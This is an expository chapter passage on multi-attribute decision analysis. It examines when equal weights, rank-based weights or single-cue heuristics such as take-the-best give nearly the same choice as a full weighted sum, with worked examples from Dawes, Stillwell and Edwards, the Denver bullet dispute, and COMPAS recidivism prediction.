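The attributes that remain after shortening still need weights, and setting them carefully takes a long time. Newman (1976), in *Differential Weighting in Multi-Attribute Utility Measurement*, mentions an energy study with 11 attributes in which it took eight hours to work out one person's preferences. Few senior officials will give an analyst that much time. They wouldn't need to if rough weights usually led to the same choice, or to one nearly as good, and a reviewer could then worry less about where the weights in a summary came from. In the 1970s several psychologists argued that people could often weight all the attributes equally and lose almost nothing.

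### Predicting with improper weights

Their evidence came from prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared expert judgment with formulas for forecasting things like a student's later success, and the formulas did better. Each formula multiplied every cue (a piece of information, such as a test score) by a weight and added up the results.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes asked how much of that success depended on the weights. He called a formula proper if its weights best fit known outcomes. Analysts usually find such weights by regression. An improper formula's weights come from another source, such as intuition, a random draw or a decision to weight all the cues equally.

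In one of Dawes's examples, the psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students in 1969, from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes tried to predict these ratings from three things known at admission: a standard test score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college was. He measured success by the correlation between predictions and ratings, which is 1 when the two rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they have no such connection.

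The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the later ratings, though Dawes could make this comparison for only 23 students. Regression weights estimated from half the students and tested on the others gave a correlation of 0.38, and equal weights gave 0.48. Dawes first standardised the cues, rescaling each to the same average and spread, because otherwise a test score of 700 would outweigh a grade average of 3.5.

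The table gives the same correlations for five studies.

| What people predicted | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
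| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

A model of the judges is a formula that researchers fit to a judge's own predictions and then use in the judge's place. These models beat the judges in all five studies, but the judges' own weights added little. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study, fixing only the direction in which each cue counted, and on average these did about as well as the models. This weakened the explanation that the models beat the judges by keeping their expertise and removing their inconsistency.

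Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which cues to look at but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had recorded did.

Mathematically, equal weights must beat the average random formula. Averaging all the random formulas gives the equal-weight formula, and averaging predictions cancels some of their errors. So if the predictions all correlate positively with an outcome, their average correlates with it more strongly than the individual predictions do on average.

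Equal weights also beat regression in three of the four studies that tested both on new cases, although two of the three used the same 90 students. Regression finds the weights that best fit its sample, including accidents of the sample that will not recur. With few cases per cue, this does more harm than treating unequal cues as equal. Dawes puts the threshold at 15 or 20 cases per cue. The Illinois data had nine students per cue, while the psychiatric data, where regression won easily, had 78 patients per cue.

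Investors have the same difficulty when they estimate the best mix of assets from past returns. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, describes work by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, who compared such mixes with dividing the money equally. They estimated that an investor choosing among 50 assets would need 500 years of data before the calculated mix reliably did better than the equal split.

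These results are about prediction, where we can eventually check the weights against an outcome. When a town weighs clean water against cost, the weights describe what the town wants, and no later event can show that it should have cared more about swimming. Dawes also recommended equal weights for some cases without a measurable outcome, but the small-sample argument doesn't apply there, so the case for equal weights has to rest on the claim that different weights give much the same answer.

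### Why different weights can give the same answer

The statistician Samuel Wilks had shown in 1938 that this often happens. If the attributes correlate positively, an option that is good on one tends to be good on the others, so it hardly matters which counts most. Even if X and Y are uncorrelated, the totals X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. As the number of attributes k grows, the average correlation between two weighted totals approaches 1, with a gap of order 1/k.

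Newman compared equal weights with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to k, the number of attributes. With up to ten uncorrelated attributes, the squared correlation between the two sets of totals never fell below about 0.79, meaning that one set accounted for at least about 79% of the variation in the other.

With two attributes, a short derivation shows exactly how the result depends on their correlation. Let x₁ and x₂ be an option's standardised scores, so that each has a variance of 1 and their correlation r equals their covariance. Suppose the true weights are w and 1 − w. The true total is y = wx₁ + (1 − w)x₂, and the equally weighted total is e = ½x₁ + ½x₂. Then:

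covariance of y and e = (1 + r)/2

variance of e = (1 + r)/2

variance of y = w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r = 1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − r)

A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances, so

correlation of y and e = √( [(1 + r)/2] / [1 − 2w(1 − w)(1 − r)] )

The table applies this to someone who gives the first attribute three times the weight of the second, so that w = 0.75.

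| Correlation between the attributes (r) | Correlation between true and equal-weight totals | Share of variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 92% |
| 0 | 0.89 | 80% |
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 57% |
| −0.93 | 0.35 | 12% |

Using equal weights does almost no harm in the first row and looks disastrous in the last. In 1976 Howard Wainer stated a theorem about when weights can be ignored. More must be better on every attribute, and the attributes must be positively correlated. In *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, Stillwell and Edwards (1979) note that Wainer made errors in estimating the loss. They accept his conclusion for prediction but deny that the attributes in decisions are usually positively correlated.

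### What happens when the bad options are gone

The objection is that someone who has to pick only one option can discard the dominated ones. Among the remaining two-attribute options, any gain on one attribute means a loss on the other, so ranking them by the first attribute exactly reverses the ranking by the second. Even if the attributes were positively correlated across the original options, they are negatively correlated across the remaining ones.

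McClelland estimated how negative the correlation gets by imagining frontiers of different shapes. The correlation is −1 if the frontier is a straight line and −0.93 if it is a quarter circle, which is the last row of the table above. Even when the tradeoff is so weak that some option scores 0.92 out of 1 on both attributes, the correlation is −0.73.

With more attributes, the correlations between pairs are less negative, because an option can offset a gain on one attribute with small losses on several. If every pair of k attributes has the same correlation, it cannot be lower than −1/(k − 1), which is −0.14 for eight attributes. McClelland calculated that, with eight attributes, equal weights could still account for as little as 3 percent of the variation in the true totals.

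Stillwell and Edwards illustrate the effect with eight imaginary cars, whose scores on four attributes they drew at random. All the attributes were positively correlated with each other. Four of the cars are dominated, and removing them changes the correlation between the second and third attributes from 0.06 to −0.89. The table shows the remaining four cars, for a buyer whose true weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1.

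| Car | First attribute | Second | Third | Fourth | Total with true weights | Total with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | 37 | 77 | 99 | 96 | 65.1 | 77.25 |
| Car 3 | 89 | 85 | 28 | 63 | 78.7 | 66.25 |
| Car 7 | 2 | 81 | 29 | 0 | 36.1 | 28.0 |
| Car 8 | 5 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 38.4 | 24.0 |

Car 2 scores highest with equal weights, but Car 3 scores highest with the buyer's own weights. By choosing Car 2, the buyer gives up 13.6 of 78.7 points, or 17.3 percent, measured from a car that scores zero on everything. The two sets of totals still correlate 0.90, mainly because both put Cars 7 and 8 far behind. McClelland pointed out this weakness of correlations.

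One invented example can't show how often this happens. David Seaver, who according to Stillwell and Edwards was the first to see the problem, tested it on a larger scale in unpublished work in 1973. He took 1,000 options with five attributes, of which 100 were not dominated, and set the true weights in the ratio 81:49:25:9:1. Totals using equal weights correlated 0.752 with totals using the true weights across all 1,000 options, but 0.514 across the 100 that were not dominated. Among those 100, nine of the ten correlations between pairs of attributes were negative.

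Newman found a similar problem in data from the Automobile Club of Southern California, which had scored 24 cars on 11 attributes. Under the club's weights, the Volvo 164E came first with 68 points. Equal weights put the BMW 530i first, with 87 points to the Volvo's 86. But the BMW scored only 59 under the club's weights, so choosing by equal weights would mean a 13 percent loss on the club's scale, even though the two cars were almost tied under equal weights.

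Dawes replied to critics of correlation that a graduate school has many places to fill and wants the best group of applicants, so a good ranking of the whole pool is exactly what it needs. That is a fair defence of his own examples. A department with 20 places can sensibly admit an applicant whom another dominates, as long as it also admits the better one, so removing dominated applicants would be a mistake. But people who approve a plan usually approve only one, so the frontier is what matters to them.

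### What a wrong weight costs

Even a low correlation across the frontier does not prove that the loss is large. Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle running from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with an option at every point, and the true weight on the first attribute is 0.75. The table shows what a chooser gets by using other weights. Losses are measured relative to an option that is worst on both attributes.

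| Weight used for the first attribute | Option chosen | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (correct) | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.79 | 0 |
| 0.70 | (0.92, 0.39) | 0.79 | 0.3% |
| 0.60 | (0.83, 0.55) | 0.76 | 3.5% |
| 0.50 | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.71 | 10.6% |
| 0.25 | (0.32, 0.95) | 0.47 | 40% |

Small mistakes in the weight lose almost no value, a result called the flat maximum. Near the correct weight, a small change moves the chosen option along the frontier, where it gains on one attribute almost as much value as it loses on the other. Losses grow faster than the size of the mistake. With equal weights, the totals reproduce only 12 percent of the variation in the true totals, but the chooser still gets nearly nine tenths of the best attainable value. The small-loss claim therefore holds much better here than the correlations suggest, provided that the chooser knows which attribute matters more.

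Using equal weights is different from leaving attributes out, though people sometimes cite the flat maximum as a reason to drop them. Equal weights keep every attribute and ignore only differences in importance, while dropping an attribute gives it a weight of zero, which may be a large error. McClelland compared the two simplifications directly, and the better one depends on the shape of the frontier. The worst cases in the table follow from his formulas for two attributes.

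| Tradeoff between the attributes | Option that equal weights choose | Most that equal weights can lose | Most that using only the heavier attribute can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | (0.53, 0.53) | 47% | 6% |
| Moderate (quarter circle) | (0.71, 0.71) | 29% | 29% |
| Weak | (0.92, 0.92) | 8% | 45% |

When the tradeoff is steep, every compromise option is poor, so choosing by the more important attribute alone beats weighting both equally unless the true weights are between 0.47 and 0.53. When the tradeoff is weak, some option is nearly the best on both attributes, and someone who looks at only one will miss it. McClelland thought moderate tradeoffs were the most common in practice, and for those neither using one attribute nor weighting both equally is safe.

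Extra attributes can make equal weights perform much worse. In the many-attribute version of the quarter circle, the squares of an option's scores add up to 1. If one attribute has a weight of 0.7 and the others share the remaining 0.3 evenly, equal weights lose 7 percent with two attributes, 31 percent with four and 50 percent with eight. With eight, looking only at the heaviest attribute loses about 1 percent. A planner who shows a reviewer a long list of attributes without saying which matter most could therefore do more harm than one who shows a single attribute, if that attribute has most of the weight.

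### Asking only for the order

In Seaver's simulation, weights in the ratio 9:7:5:3:1 did nearly as well as the true weights, which were far more uneven. The correlation was 0.970 across all the options and 0.959 across the survivors. When he reversed the order of the weights, the correlation across the survivors was negative. McClelland similarly found that with the quarter-circle frontier and a true weight of 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 keeps at least 95 percent of the best value. It may therefore be enough to ask people to rank the attributes by importance. Roszkowska observes that people are usually more confident about such rankings than about numbers, and that groups can agree on them more easily.

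An analyst then needs a rule for turning the ranking of attributes into weights. *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2017) compares several. For five attributes, rank-sum weights are in the ratio 5:4:3:2:1, and rank-reciprocal weights are in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3 : 1/4 : 1/5. The rank-order centroid is the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. With two attributes, the larger weight could be anything from 0.5 to 1, so the centroid sets it at 0.75.

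| Rank of attribute | Equal | Rank sum | Rank reciprocal | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Danielson and Ekenberg simulated two million decisions in which the chooser has exact weights but reports only their order. With six attributes and six options, centroid weights found the option that was best under the exact weights 84.8 percent of the time, and equal weights found it 57.5 percent of the time. A random pick would find it 17 percent of the time. These figures assume that every set of weights adding up to 1 is equally likely. If the simulation instead draws each weight separately and then rescales them, the exact weights tend to be more alike. Centroid weights then found the best option 80.1 percent of the time, equal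 weights 67.4 percent, and a blend of the rank-sum and rank-reciprocal formulas 85.1 percent.

So which formula is most accurate depends on what we assume people's weights look like. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* had found the centroid the most accurate of three formulas, all of which did surprisingly well. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* instead used a large sample of weights that people had given. The blended formula came closest to those weights, and the centroid did relatively poorly. A simple rule that makes each weight 71.6 percent of the one above it was about as good as the blend on most measures.

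Stillwell and Edwards tested rank weights, which are calculated from the attributes' order of importance, on real decisions. In 1977 the Los Angeles school district asked Edwards to help evaluate plans for desegregating its schools. The evaluation compared seven plans on 144 detailed attributes, which he thought was far too many, but he could not cut any without offending someone. Totals from every rank formula correlated at least 0.98 with totals from the school board's averaged weights, while totals from equal weights correlated at most 0.92. Every method, including equal weights, put the same plan first, so finding the top plan did not require judging which attributes mattered more.

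Stillwell and Edwards's second case involved six hypothetical sites for nuclear waste and weights from ten specialists. Of the 15 pairs of sites, equal weights put two in the wrong order, rank-sum weights one, and rank-reciprocal weights five. They conclude that rank weights were superior throughout, but this result doesn't support that. Ranking the criteria correctly helps only if the formula's weights are about as uneven as the real ones.

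An order also contains less information when the list is long. In the eight-attribute example above, where one attribute has a weight of 0.7, centroid weights would put that attribute first but give it only 0.34, and would lose 18 percent as a result. It would help to ask the chooser for the weight of the most important attribute too, as Stillwell and Edwards suggest, and derive the other weights from that weight and the order. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* compared ranks with judgments of how many times heavier one attribute is than another, when both contain random error. The ratio judgments did better under some conditions, so people who can give a little more than an order probably should.

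### Eighty kinds of bullet

McClelland's police ammunition example, used to explain loss, comes from a real dispute that both sides of the argument about weights have cited as support. In 1974 the Denver Police Department wanted to replace its round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which it said were better at stopping a person from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others objected that hollow-point bullets caused far worse injuries. Both the department and its opponents hired ballistics experts and argued over particular bullets.

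The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated the two questions. They asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and got three attributes: stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Then they asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each. Because the policymakers could not agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the three equally. They found a bullet that had more stopping power than the one the police were using and was less likely to cause serious injury than either that bullet or the hollow-point the police had asked for. The city council and all the other parties accepted it.

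Dawes took this to show that what matters is finding the right attributes and then adding up the scores. He pointed out that only eight bullets were not dominated, so any weighting rule would have picked one of those eight. Much of the gain in Denver needed no weights, because the new bullet beat the old one on both stopping power and injury. The city could have discovered that just by rating the bullets on what it cared about.

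Choosing among the eight bullets is harder. Only the three that McClelland compared can win under a weighted sum. The other five, like the option scoring (40, 40) in the first section, lose whatever the weights. If stopping power and avoidance of injury are the only attributes, the safest bullet wins when the weight on stopping power is below 0.33, the middle one wins between 0.33 and 0.54, and the one with the most stopping power wins above that. With equal weights, the middle bullet wins. The loss from using equal weights is at most about 15 percent if the true weight on stopping power is below 0.6, but it reaches 72 percent for someone who cares only about stopping power.

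Rank weights would keep the loss under 12 percent for anyone who knew which attribute mattered more. Someone who gets the order wrong can lose much more. For example, a person whose true weight on stopping power is 0.4 but who uses 0.6 loses 36 percent. In Denver, the two sides disagreed about the order itself, since the police put stopping power first and their opponents put injury first. Rank weights would have helped each side choose a bullet, but they would not have helped the city decide which side to follow.

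Equal weights gave the city a compromise both sides could accept, but they were less neutral than they look. The ballistics experts' ratings for serious injury and for danger to bystanders were almost identical, so counting both gives injury two thirds of the weight and stopping power one third. With those weights, the middle bullet at best ties with the safest one on McClelland's rounded scores. If the analysts had counted injury once, equal weights would have given stopping power half the weight, and the middle bullet would have won clearly.

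## Deciding on one or a few cues

Weighting all the attributes equally still requires looking up every one. A more drastic simplification is to look up one or two and ignore the rest. If that works nearly as well as a full analysis, a one-page summary may be enough even for a large decision. Most of the research is about predicting which of two things will turn out better.

### Two simple rules

Suppose the town has chosen its sewage works and now needs a construction firm. It wants the firm that will finish with less delay, and it knows four facts about each of two bidders. The figures are invented.

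| Cue | Validity | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished its last project on time | 0.80 | Yes | Yes |
| Has built a sewage works before | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| Has its own design team | 0.65 | No | Yes |
| Is based in the region | 0.60 | No | Yes |

The validity of a cue is the proportion of past comparisons in which it favored the correct option, counting only those in which it favored one. Suppose the town's records contain 50 pairs of firms in which only one firm had built a sewage works before, and that firm had the shorter delay in 35 of them. The validity of the cue is then 35/50, or 0.70.

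*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) proposed a rule called take-the-best for people with limited time and knowledge. Under this rule, the town looks up the most valid cue first. If the firms differ on that cue, the town picks the firm that does better on it and stops. Otherwise it moves to the next cue. Both firms finished their last project on time, so the first cue doesn't separate them. Only Firm A has built a sewage works, so the town picks Firm A and never looks at the design team or the location.

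Tallying applies equal weights to prediction. The town counts the cues favouring each firm, finds two for A and three for B, and picks B.

The right rule here depends on how much each cue matters. If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, Firm A wins 12 to 11. If they are 4, 3, 2 and 2, Firm B wins 8 to 7, even though the order of importance is the same.

### The contests with regression

Gigerenzer and Goldstein first tested take-the-best in a computer simulation, using it to judge which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It matched or beat its rivals, including multiple regression. One question about cities is a narrow test, so Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) ran a similar comparison on 20 data sets. Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart* mentions school dropout rates and the fertility of fish as two of the things predicted. The researchers fitted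 each method to half of the cases in a data set and tested it on the other half. The table gives averages over the 20 data sets, and accuracy is the share of pairs that each method got right.

| Method | Cues looked up | Accuracy on the cases used for fitting | Accuracy on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
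| Take-the-best with cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fitted the known cases best, but its accuracy fell by nine points on new ones, while that of take-the-best fell by four. On the new cases, take-the-best was three points more accurate than regression and used less than a third of the information. Much of this advantage depended on looking at the right cue first, since stopping early with the cues in random order was the least accurate of the four methods (last row).

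The contest favoured the simple rules in two ways. The only sophisticated method in the table was ordinary regression, which does badly with few cases, as Dawes had shown. The researchers also turned every cue into a yes or no, which removes information that regression can use and take-the-best mostly can't. The results leave open why ignoring five cues out of eight did so little harm. The ignored cues may rarely have changed the answer, even for someone who knew the exact weights. Or they may have contained useful information, but the researchers had too few cases to estimate their weights well.

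### When later cues cannot change the answer

Three patterns can make the first few cues sufficient, and the simplest is dominance. If Firm A dominates Firm B, take-the-best, tallying and any set of positive weights all pick Firm A.

The next pattern, cumulative dominance, uses the order of the weights as well. Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (2013), illustrates it with two piles of American coins. One has 6 one-dollar coins, 4 fifty-cent coins and 2 ten-cent coins, and the other has 3, 5 and 1. Neither pile dominates, because the second has more fifty-cent coins. But we can count the coins from the most valuable kind down and compare the running totals, which are 6, 10 and 12 for the first pile and 3, 8 and 9 for the second. The first pile is ahead at every stage, so it is worth more. A visitor who knew only the order of the coins' values, not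 the values themselves, could still choose correctly.

A little algebra shows why. Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the first option's lead over the second on three attributes, and w₁, w₂ and w₃ the weights, from heaviest to lightest. The first option's total lead is

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ = (w₁ − w₂)d₁ + (w₂ − w₃)(d₁ + d₂) + w₃(d₁ + d₂ + d₃)

Because the weights get smaller, w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₃ cannot be negative. So if the running totals d₁, d₁ + d₂ and d₁ + d₂ + d₃ are not negative, the weighted total isn't either. Conversely, if a rival is ahead on the running total at some stage, some weights in the same order make the rival win, such as equal weights up to that stage and zero afterwards.

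Firm A's running totals are 1, 2, 2, 2, and Firm B's are 1, 1, 2, 3. Firm B overtakes Firm A at the last cue, so the order of the weights did not settle the choice. If Firm B were not based in the region, its totals would be 1, 1, 2, 2, and Firm A would win under any weights in that order.

The third pattern concerns the weights themselves. Weights are noncompensatory if each is at least as large as all the later ones put together, as with 8, 4, 2 and 1. If every cue is a yes or no, nothing that comes after the first difference can then reverse it, so take-the-best and the full weighted sum agree every time, provided that take-the-best looks up the cues in order of weight. (Validity may give a different order, because it measures each cue alone and ignores any overlap with the others.)

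When the attributes are quantities, noncompensatory weights don't guarantee that the attribute with the largest weight decides. The managers who compared the nuclear waste sites gave repository cost a weight of 0.75, three times the weight of everything else combined. But transport cost varied by almost $500 million, so it could have decided between two sites whose repository costs were within $100 million of each other.

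### How common these patterns are

Şimşek looked for the three patterns in 51 real data sets from fields such as medicine, sports, ecology and economics, each with 3 to 21 attributes and 12 to 601 objects. For each pair of objects, Şimşek estimated the weights with a regression on other objects, then checked which patterns held. Each data set was analyzed twice, once with its original numbers and once with every attribute split at the median into high and low.

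| Average over 51 data sets | Original numbers | High or low only |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with dominance | 25% | 51% |
| Pairs with cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% |
| Regressions with noncompensatory weights | – | 17% |
| Pairs where the first cue that differed agreed with the full weighted sum | 83% | 93% |

The first two rows include tied pairs. Noncompensatory weights were uncommon, and in 32 of the 51 data sets they almost never occurred. But the first cue that differed usually agreed with the full weighted sum, because the later cues happened not to outweigh it. Choosing by that cue alone was, on average, 93.5 percent as accurate as the weighted sum with the original numbers and 97.6 percent as accurate with the split ones.

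This is good evidence for the same-choice claim, but part of the agreement comes from splitting the attributes into high and low. The weighted sum picked the better object 79 percent of the time with the original numbers, but only 74 percent with the split ones. So a rule that nearly matches the weighted sum on split data is matching a weaker standard, and it picks the better object about 72 percent of the time. An options memo that replaces the quantities in an analysis with ticks and crosses also makes the choice look simpler by hiding how large the differences are.

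Some cases were also much worse than the averages. In the worst of the 51 data sets, the first cue was only about half as accurate as the weighted sum, no better than a coin toss. Şimşek took the order and direction of the cues from the regression, so the study shows that a good order usually exists, but not whether a person would find it without the regression.

Dominated options inflate this agreement, as they did for equal weights. Şimşek's averages imply that, once we remove the pairs where one object dominated or tied with the other, the first cue agreed with the weighted sum in roughly 77 percent of the remaining pairs with the original numbers and 86 percent with the split ones. By chance, it would agree in half of them. So the first cue is still informative when options involve a real tradeoff, but it sometimes picks differently from the full sum.

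Baucells and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion theoretically. They assumed that each option either has or lacks each attribute, that attributes are assigned to options at random, and that the chooser knows only the order of the attributes' weights. In the simplest version, every attribute is equally likely to be present or absent. For two options, their model gives these probabilities, again counting ties.

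| Number of attributes | One option dominates | One option cumulatively dominates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72% | 97% |
| 5 | 44% | 87% |
| 10 | 11% | 67% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 49% |

Dominance almost disappears as the list of attributes grows, but cumulative dominance declines slowly. With ten attributes, one option cumulatively dominates the other in 63 percent of the pairs where neither dominates. In calculations for up to ten options and ten attributes, cumulative dominance was nearly certain when most options had most of the attributes, or when options that were good on one attribute tended strongly to be good on others.

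They also put an upper limit on the loss in the remaining cases. Suppose there are k attributes, and one option's running total is at least as high as every rival's at every attribute down to r. Someone who decides by going through the attributes in order then loses at most (k − r)/k of the value scale. In the example of the two firms, if we treat the cues as attributes, k is 4 and r is 3, so someone who chooses Firm A loses at most a quarter of the scale, and exactly a quarter if all four weights are equal.

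Tallying, or counting attributes, has no such protection. Suppose one option has only the heaviest of three attributes and another has only the two lighter ones. Choosing by the heaviest attribute can lose at most a third of the total weight, while tallying can lose almost all of it, because the heaviest attribute may have nearly all the weight. Carrasco and Baucells (2008), in *Tight Upper Bounds for the Expected Loss of Lexicographic Heuristics*, later showed that the average loss from considering attributes in order of weight is substantially smaller than the first bound implied. That bound assumed the worst case, in which the chosen option lacks every remaining attribute and a rival has them all.

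*Why Do Simple Heuristics Perform Well in Choices with Binary Attributes?* reports that, with yes-or-no attributes, the two simple rules, going in order and counting with ties broken in order, sometimes come close to perfect performance, and that when one is wrong or doesn't apply, the other is correct. A reviewer could apply both to the same table in a minute and look more closely if the rules disagree, as they do for the two firms.

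These results depend heavily on the attributes being yes-or-no. In *Cumulative dominance in multi-attribute choice*, Katsikopoulos, Egozcue and Garcia (2014) let attributes take any value in a range and found that a cumulatively dominant option was common in only a minority of choice problems. When there was one, it was almost always the best option, even when the attributes interacted and a plain weighted sum was no longer correct.

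Morton's house example shows the problem with quantities. Price has the heaviest weight, and the cheap house beats the charming one on it by 95 to 50. Closeness to the centre has the next heaviest weight, and adding it puts the charming house ahead by 120 to 95. The order of the weights therefore isn't enough to choose between them.

Baucells and colleagues also leave for future work the case where options that are good on one attribute tend to be bad on another, which is the usual situation on a Pareto frontier. They conclude that the key skill for managers is identifying and ranking the most relevant attributes, since exact weights may add little. That skill seems less common than they assume, given the business students who could not think of their own most important objective.

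### When there is too little data to use the rest

Everything so far would hold even for someone who knew the true weights. Scarce data is a separate reason to ignore cues. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) explains this reason by distinguishing bias from variance. Bias is the error from using too simple a formula. Variance is the error from fitting a formula to a small sample, since another sample would have given different weights. Leaving out a cue adds bias but removes the variance from estimating its weight.

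Suppose an analyst predicts the delay on a building project from two standardised, uncorrelated cues with true weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Delays also vary by chance, with a variance of 1. A weight estimated from n past projects has a variance of about 1/n, so estimating both weights adds about 2/n to the average squared error, on top of the error from chance. Dropping the weaker cue instead adds about 1/n for estimating the stronger cue's weight, plus 0.2² = 0.04 for leaving out the weaker cue.

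Dropping the weaker cue is therefore better when 1/n is larger than 0.04, which means fewer than 25 past projects. The two methods tie at exactly 25, and using both cues is better with more. A planner with far more data, or a better understanding of what causes delays, would not have this reason to ignore the weaker cue.

Some cognitive scientists reply that ignoring information is not what helps, even when data are scarce. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which is a belief about the weights before seeing the data, and revises it as evidence comes in. An analyst who believes that the second weight is probably small will estimate it and then shrink the estimate towards zero, shrinking it more when there are fewer data. Dropping the cue is the extreme case, in which the prior is so strong that no evidence could move the weight from zero. Tallying likewise amounts to being certain in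 advance that all the weights are equal.

In the example, the best multiplier for the estimated second weight is 0.04/(0.04 + 1/n). The table gives the average squared error for each method, leaving out the part due to chance.

| Past projects | Estimate both weights | Drop the weaker cue | Shrink the weaker weight | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.060 | 0.50 |
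| 100 | 0.020 | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.80 |

Shrinking does best in every row. The researchers who make this argument found the same in their own simulations, where models between full regression and the simple rules always did better than either. They conclude that simple rules do well because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of the world, and that reducing a cue's influence is better than ignoring it.

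The example makes shrinkage look better than it would in practice, because the multiplier uses the true size of the weaker weight, which a real analyst would have to guess. But a wrong guess leads to less error than leaving the cue out. If the weaker weight were really 0.6, an analyst with ten projects who used the same multiplier would have an error of about 0.19 from that weight, compared with 0.10 from estimating it in full and 0.36 from dropping the cue.

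In Şimşek's study, the first cue alone came close to the accuracy of a regression that shrank its weights, which is a good remedy for scarce data. Shrinking the weights improved the regression's accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, though by much more in a few data sets. Scarce data therefore can't explain much of the first cue's success. The explanation must be mostly the structure of the data sets, where the later cues seldom changed the answer.

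As with equal weights, the argument from scarce data applies only to prediction. Scarce data can justify using only a few cues to predict how much a plan will cost or how late it will be, but it can't justify shortening the list of what the town cares about.

### Two cues in court

Some high-stakes predictions also work about as well with a few cues as with many. American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and judges may see it when they set bail or sentences. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) tested predictions of who would be arrested again within two years, using the records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was right for 65.4 percent of them. A formula with only two cues, the defendant's age and number of previous convictions, was right for 66.8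 percent, and adding five more cues did not improve it.

News reports contrasted the two cues with the 137 questions on the COMPAS questionnaire. The company that sells the score replied that most of those questions serve other purposes and that the risk score uses six inputs. It is fairer to say that two cues did as well as six.

Dressel and Farid also asked people recruited online to predict from short descriptions of the defendants, and groups of 20 voting together were about as accurate as COMPAS. Lin, Jung, Goel and Skeem (2020) repeated this experiment. People did about as well as the formulas when they learned the right answer after every case, but did worse without that feedback, which judges seldom get. This weakens the finding about people but not the one about the two-cue formula.

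A tie at 65 percent is also only about 10 points better than predicting that no defendant would be arrested again. About 45 percent were, so that prediction would have been right about 55 percent of the time. Two cues are enough to get most of this small improvement.

Salganik and colleagues (2020) found much the same in a larger study. They gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 families from the Fragile Families study, which had followed thousands of American children from birth, most of them born to unmarried parents. The data included 12,942 variables collected up to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could use any method, and many used machine learning.

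The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld. The best predictions accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5 percent in each of the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did only slightly worse. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth, and the fourth was an earlier measure of the outcome.

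Here a few cues predicted the outcome about as well as many because almost none of the measured variables predicted it well. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. Some of the causes were events that nobody could have foreseen when the children were nine, and others were things the surveys had never asked about. Lundberg and colleagues concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with large data sets and complex algorithms.

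When a short formula is as accurate as a long one, the short one may contain nearly everything that matters, or both may leave out most of it. A reviewer who learns that four variables do as well as thousands should also check how accurate the better formula is, because that distinguishes the two cases.

Even an accurate prediction would leave the judge with a tradeoff. Detaining someone who would not have offended and releasing someone who goes on to offend are different harms, and the judge has to decide how many of one to accept to avoid the other. Measuring predictions by accuracy gives both mistakes equal weight.

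## Finding the few uncertain inputs that matter

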